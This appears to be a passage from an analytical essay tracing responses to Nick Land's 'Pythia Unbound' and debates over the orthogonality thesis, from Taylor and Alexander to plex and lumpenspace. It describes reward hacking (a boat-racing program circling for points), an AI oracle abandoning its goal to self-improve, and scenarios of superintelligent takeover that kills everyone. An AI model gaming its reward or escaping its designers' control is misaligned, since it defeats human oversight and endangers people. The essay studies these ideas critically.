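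She also doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which should change with evidence, and values, which shouldn't. Suppose Anna thinks rain and sunshine equally likely and cares equally about her comfort in both. Ben thinks rain twice as likely as sunshine, but cares half as much about his comfort when it rains. For Ben, rain has a weight of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and sunshine has a weight of 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. He therefore makes the same choices as Anna, and nobody could tell from those choices alone which of them held which beliefs and values. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency. It shows that we can't separate beliefs from values by observing behaviour, but an engineer who wrote a machine's code might still keep them apart.

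She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is roughly three degrees, which is almost Land's diagonal, though she isn't sure what question she is answering with that number. She compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a strong current, where it is useless either to ignore the current or to stop steering.

Dai asked Taylor whether this changed much in practice. If superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those are acceptable to humans, getting a good one seems as important as ever. Taylor replied that it was less important, because people would have less influence than Yudkowsky had hoped. She also thought it impossible to carry existing human values over unchanged, and preferred to look for ways to limit the drift in values over modest gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this in coherent extrapolated volition,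 which starts from what people would want after more thought, but Taylor thinks he underestimated how hard the extrapolation is.

If Taylor is right, Friendly AI is harder than its supporters believed, and a machine that kept today's human values exactly as they are may be impossible. But Land's argument holds only if every other value gives way to intelligence, and Taylor's argument allows for a superintelligence that still cares about people, in some form, after it has thought for a very long time.

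### Evidence from real AI systems

Experience with real AI systems bears more directly on Dewey's story than on Land's reply to it. Dewey worried that a machine would pursue its reward in ways its builders never intended, and small cases of this are well known. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program the lab had trained to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it circled there collecting points instead of finishing the race. But it was still pursuing the score it had been trained on, whereas Land wanted the oracle to give up its reward and make itself more intelligent.

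## How neoreactionaries and rationalists have read it, 2013 to 2026

"Pythia Unbound" drew little discussion of its own for about ten years. People who argued with Land about artificial intelligence were mostly answering his longer posts, or his general view that competition would eliminate human purposes. There is no known neoreactionary reply to the post itself. Any comments on it went offline with the blog.

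### The neoreactionaries

Michael Anissimov, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he became a neoreactionary, held that the economy "should (and must be) subordinated to something beyond itself". Land answered in "Monkey Business" that modern history had already reversed means and ends. In his account, people built tools and markets to serve their purposes, but the tools came to dominate society, and gathering more resources became a purpose in itself. For example, a company sells shoes to pay for a larger shoe factory, then does the same again. Land called the alternative "advocacy for the perpetuation of stupidity". By "monkey business" he meant the contests over status and mates that evolutionary psychology predicts, and he thought capitalism won people's cooperation by offering them a better version of these contests.

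The dispute carried over to AI. In "Against Orthogonality" Land counted Anissimov among those who treat intelligence as an instrument for values that come from somewhere else. Anissimov wanted the economy to serve such values, roughly as Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to, and Land rejected both ideas for the same reason. But even if Land was right about what markets had become, that did not refute Anissimov, who was arguing about what they should be. Land could answer him only with the argument from competition again, by showing that no society could put its economy back under control and survive.

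A blogger who wrote as Nyan addressed the subject of the post more directly. He separated three questions: whether an unconstrained intelligence explosion was possible, whether anyone could bring it about, and whether anyone should want it. He suspected that Land thought it wrong for humans to impose their own direction on Pythia. Land replied in "Will-to-Think" that the three questions differ only on the surface. If the will-to-think "cannot make itself wanted", he wrote, it can't make itself at all. This is surprising because it makes Pythia depend on people wanting it, at least at the start, which gives anyone who doesn't want it a good reason to refuse to help.

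Land also came to doubt that he and the other neoreactionaries belonged together. In "IQ Shredders" he complained that successful cities attract talented people and then keep them too busy to have children. He suggested that one capitalist answer was to turn the human species into "auto-intelligenic robotized capital", though he didn't expect reactionaries to like it. In "Rift Markers" he told his fellow techno-commercialists that they were really English classical liberals. He proposed that the two camps separate and "start plotting against each other".

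### Scott Alexander's answer to Land

The best-known rationalist answer to Land's wider view is "Meditations on Moloch", which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2014. It discusses Land and other neoreactionaries but not Dewey's oracle. Alexander takes the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and uses it for any situation in which competitors give up something they value to stay ahead, until all of them are worse off.

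One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Every farm produces waste that costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If all the farms use one, each earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Each of the others can also gain $299 by switching off their filter, whatever the rest do, but if they all do it, every farm goes back to earning nothing.

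Alexander concedes that competition of this kind can destroy anything people care about. If giving up art or leisure brings an advantage, those who keep them will fall behind. He thinks people still have such things largely because they have resources to spare and because physical limits restrict how hard anyone can compete. He expects technology to remove both protections. That is very close to Land's view of where history is going.

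Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from it. Since governments and companies are themselves caught up in competition, the only power he finds that could stand above it is a superintelligence. The first machine to improve itself might become a singleton. "It might be Moloch," he writes. "But it might be something on our side." If several such machines arrived together, he thought, humanity would be "super-doomed". His hope therefore requires a singleton, and requires someone to solve the Friendly AI problem before it appears. He calls the god on humanity's side Elua, and says that Elua's enemies tend to suffer "unfortunate accidents". This hints that kindness has some advantage of its own in the struggle, but he never explains what it is.

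LessWrong users showed little interest in Land's case against orthogonality for some years after this. One survey of his philosophy, posted while Outside in was still online, omitted the case and called most of his writing "probably garbage". It compared accelerationism to Cookie Clicker, a computer game in which the player spends cookies on machines that make more cookies and never eats any. One commenter linked to the posts the survey had omitted. Another, without addressing Land's argument, guessed that he had seen so many of his ideals fail that he stopped having any, so that philosophy could no longer hurt him.

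### Taylor's review and the compendium

Interest revived on 17 September 2024, when Taylor published her review of *Xenosystems*. Followers of Land had been recommending the book to her. She accepted that she was a neoreactionary by Land's definition, although she had only ever voted for Democrats. She said the will-to-think was the main thing she had gained from reading him.

Taylor also found a conflict in Land's politics. In "Hell-Baked", he says that Darwinian selection has no limits. Elsewhere he describes governments that run as businesses and learn from experiments, with dissatisfied people free to leave. She pointed out that such a government might eventually learn to predict what selection would reward. Nobody would then gain anything by leaving, and the government could become a singleton, in which case Land's own programme would have ended the competition.

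Taylor expected Land's followers to outlast the ordinary opponents of AI, because they could move to countries with fewer rules. She expected people working on Friendly AI to side with those opponents to gain time. She thought it more likely that humans would influence a superintelligence in the way early typewriters influenced modern keyboards, whose layout survives mostly because it came first. One commenter doubted the politics, writing that successful capitalists usually try to protect their position by raising barriers against newcomers, and that Land gave no reason to think techno-commercialists would behave better.

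The review prompted the LessWrong user lumpenspace to post the compendium of Land's writing. The argument in the comments contains the first direct responses to "Pythia Unbound" that are easy to find, although the commenters were reading a reworded text. The post got enough downvotes that lumpenspace asked what he had done wrong. One reader spent about ten minutes trying to work out which parts were Land's.

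The harshest critic called the compendium a "propaganda pamphlet". It opens with "Hell-Baked", in which Land denies that his movement is fascist and says many educated people at least nominally share his Darwinism. The critic thought this piece was included to make horrible ideas seem daring, since it adds nothing to the case against orthogonality. The critic also thought that in "Pythia Unbound" Land only describes the oracle and cheers for it. The critic recommended "Meditations on Moloch" instead, because Alexander sets out what is true in Land's view and then argues with it.

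lumpenspace replied that the first part of "Pythia Unbound" passes an ideological Turing test, meaning that it states the opposing view well enough to satisfy people who hold it. He said he had heard from reliable sources that Bostrom was satisfied with it as far as the expansion of the Sun. But that part retells Dewey's story, so Bostrom's approval would say little about whether Land understood his opponents.

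The critic then wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a defender of orthogonality keeps asking Land why a superintelligence would drop its goal, and Land can only accuse him of human chauvinism. The critic invited lumpenspace to correct any line. Lumpenspace declined, saying that the critic had failed the Turing test too, and recommended Taylor's essay on obliqueness. The critic was right about "Pythia Unbound", which has no argument. The complaint is less fair to the rest of the compendium, because "Will-to-Think" gives reasons, though poor ones.

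Other commenters had more interesting objections. One accepted for the sake of argument that self-preservation and the other drives are the only final goals, but argued that a mind still has to decide what counts as the self it is preserving. If it sees ensuring a particular outcome as part of who it is, it will behave exactly like a mind with that outcome as a final goal. Land's claim about the drives could then be true and still allow for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, or to paperclips.

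The user TsviBT denied that selection must go on forever. He argued that, in principle, a body could have an immune system that never loses to an infection, and a world government could choose what happens to the reachable universe. A defender of Land replied that the only alternative to selection was stagnation. TsviBT answered that people already vary and select ideas in their heads without anybody dying, and that he could learn most new mathematics without changing his values.

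In the discussion under Taylor's review, another defender had offered a more empirical argument for Land. He compared a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human, and observed that curiosity and the wish for more intelligence increase from each to the next. They do, but all except the thermostat are animals that evolved on one planet, where curiosity helped some of them find food and avoid danger. The pattern is weak evidence about a machine whose goals come from its designers or its training.

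### plex's warning about Pythia

In the essay "Pythia", the pseudonymous AI safety writer plex takes Land's prediction seriously and wants to prevent it from coming true. For plex, Pythia is an extremely intelligent, power-seeking entity whose only value is maximising itself. The essay begins with Land's writing from "three decades ago" and his idea that capitalism is an invasion from the future.

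plex explains the invasion without any time travel. Someone who expects to regret a second packet of crisps may put it out of reach, so a prediction about the future changes what happens now. In the same way, people who expect powerful AI invest in it and help to bring it about. Like Land, plex expects competition to weed out every other value, and thinks this pressure would survive even in a singleton, because parts of a large mind may compete with one another.

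The history needs some correction. The invasion from the future does come from "Machinic Desire", but the 1990s passages plex draws on don't call the invader Pythia. Land took that name from a story about an oracle twenty years later, on his blog. He also meant something narrower by it, an AI that puts its own intelligence first. plex's Pythia puts power first and needs only as much intelligence as power requires. Land admired his own Pythia, but it isn't obvious that he would have to admire plex's.

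plex is less fatalistic than Land. A well-designed superintelligence might be stable enough to last, if it kept uncorrupted copies of itself and checked constantly for changes in its values. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and others have developed proofs that AI can't be fully controlled or verified. plex answers that these mostly concern arbitrarily powerful systems or programs in general, and may not rule out one program that people chose because it was unusually easy to understand. But plex considers training by reward, or setting AIs to watch other AIs, wildly insufficient. Without a permanent solution, plex expects Pythia to kill everyone and use up the Earth and the Sun.

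The claim that any agent with another value must lose is too strong, for the same reasons that Land's version is. One commenter added that power isn't a single quantity. An agent may have to choose between two ways of becoming more powerful, neither clearly better, and its other values could settle the choice. Another commenter used the name Pythia for the argument itself. In this commenter's account, people who accept the argument come to believe that building superintelligence solves every problem, including the danger from superintelligence, so they start another lab to save the world from the existing ones.

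### The 2026 argument about selection

lumpenspace made his own case in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), which acknowledges the compendium as a strong influence. He concedes at once that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. He also concedes that a superintelligence might understand human morality perfectly and ignore it. He denies only that a mind which reflects on itself, improves itself and has to compete is likely to keep a trivial goal that it picked up in training. This is a more careful position than Land's.

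His most original argument is that a stupid goal puts a mind at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human word for a bent piece of wire. A mind that keeps discovering deeper physics must keep translating the word into its new picture of the world, and must defend the goal against changes that would make the mind more adaptable. lumpenspace expects such a mind to lose to rivals that care directly about intelligence and power. The disadvantage is real, but he doesn't estimate its size, and it might be tiny for a machine that can run a galaxy. "Intelligence" would also need translating, since it is no easier than "paperclip" to define in terms of particles.

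He also argues from human history that goals become broader as minds become more capable, since an urge to explore the next valley has grown into mapping the radiation left over from the Big Bang. But his examples of human interests, which include monasteries, animal welfare and people who ruin their lives over chess, suggest that intelligence takes old drives in many different directions. This is closer to Taylor's view than to Land's.

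One critic said the essay attacked a claim that nobody makes. Even in its strong form, the orthogonality thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of minds could build from scratch. It was never a prediction that competition is equally likely to produce any goal, which is obviously false. Taylor replied that people do use the thesis to dismiss any suggestion that an AI might develop more interesting goals. A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum provides a little evidence for this, since 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. The sample is too small to show how common the mistake is, but the critic was wrong if he thought nobody made it.

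Another commenter predicted Yudkowsky would agree that a superintelligence would notice where its goal came from, but say it wouldn't care, just as people don't give up their affections on learning that these evolved. Taylor suggested a mechanism that might support lumpenspace's argument. If one simple part of a mind scores possible futures and the other parts do the thinking, the thinking parts might develop their own aims as they get cleverer and learn to work around the scorer. She allowed that such a mind could still settle on a fixed goal later.

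lumpenspace regards a singleton as the most serious difficulty for his case. His essay says that a power which has defeated all its rivals must still repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for surprises, and that all of this rewards intelligence. In the comments he compared such a power to Rome and the British Empire, which ruled their worlds for a time and then declined. But empires are made of people who die and have to be replaced by others with different aims. A machine that could copy itself exactly wouldn't have that problem. And a singleton that needs intelligence for maintenance can value it as a means, while it spends everything left over on paperclips.

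The most damaging objection to Land's hopes is that competition may not favour intelligence at all, because thinking uses energy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a simple self-copying space probe collects 100 units of energy and spends 1 on thinking, which leaves 99 for making copies. A clever probe that spends 20 units on thinking must collect 119 to keep up. It will manage this while there are better methods to discover, but once technology reaches the limits set by physics, the extra thinking may bring in no extra energy. The commenter who raised the problem imagined the universe filling with "locusts", probes just intelligent enough to spread and eat.

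Taylor answered that humans use more energy than ants and can do far more with it, and that in a war between civilisations good strategy would matter more than having more probes. She is probably right as long as there is something left to discover or somebody to fight, but nobody in the discussion showed that there always would be. If there isn't, selection could produce plex's power-seeker without the mind that Land wanted.

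lumpenspace refused an invitation to distance himself from Land's cheering. A universe of paperclips would be worthless, he wrote, while growing intelligence was "the only process we know that can generate new value". When someone asked what he meant by value, he said it meant interesting things, in the judgement of the most intelligent agent available. That makes it true by definition that the winner's universe is valuable, and a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would pass the same test.

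### Silicon Valley and Negarestani

By then Land had admirers who were much more influential than his blog's readers. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen listed him among the "patron saints" of "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". plex credits him with much of the thinking behind effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. A 2026 profile called him "Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher". The enthusiasm is selective, since Andreessen promises that technology will make people richer and freer, whereas Land told the oracle to get rid of people.

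Taylor had written in her review that someone so averse to mass movements could hardly be a political threat. That is less reassuring if his readers own companies and can speed up AI without winning an election.

Land isn't known to have discussed "Pythia Unbound" in his recent interviews. lumpenspace, who thanked Land in the acknowledgements to the 2026 essay, reports that Land still expects everything to converge on more intelligence. lumpenspace describes this expectation as part of a "Gnostic Calvinist" cosmology and hopes to persuade Land to write it down. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the blog.

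The philosopher Reza Negarestani attacked this outlook in a talk that Triple Ampersand published on 26 December 2025. He had been asked to recast his earlier essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" as a confrontation with Land and his followers, which he said forced a decision about what counts as philosophy. In his title he calls Land's side "anti-philosophy", and he complains of a position that shuts out reasons. Land's confidence that Pythia will win is open to the same complaint. Even if Pythia is certain to come, that is no reason to welcome it, just as the certainty of death is no reason to welcome dying. If it isn't certain, people's choices help decide whether it comes, and Land needs to give them a reason to choose it.

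Negarestani also thinks human beings should be willing to revise what they are, perhaps until little of the present picture of humanity remains, so he can't easily be dismissed as merely afraid for his species. But he expects people to make those revisions by giving reasons and answering objections, and a process that defeats everyone who disagrees with it does neither.
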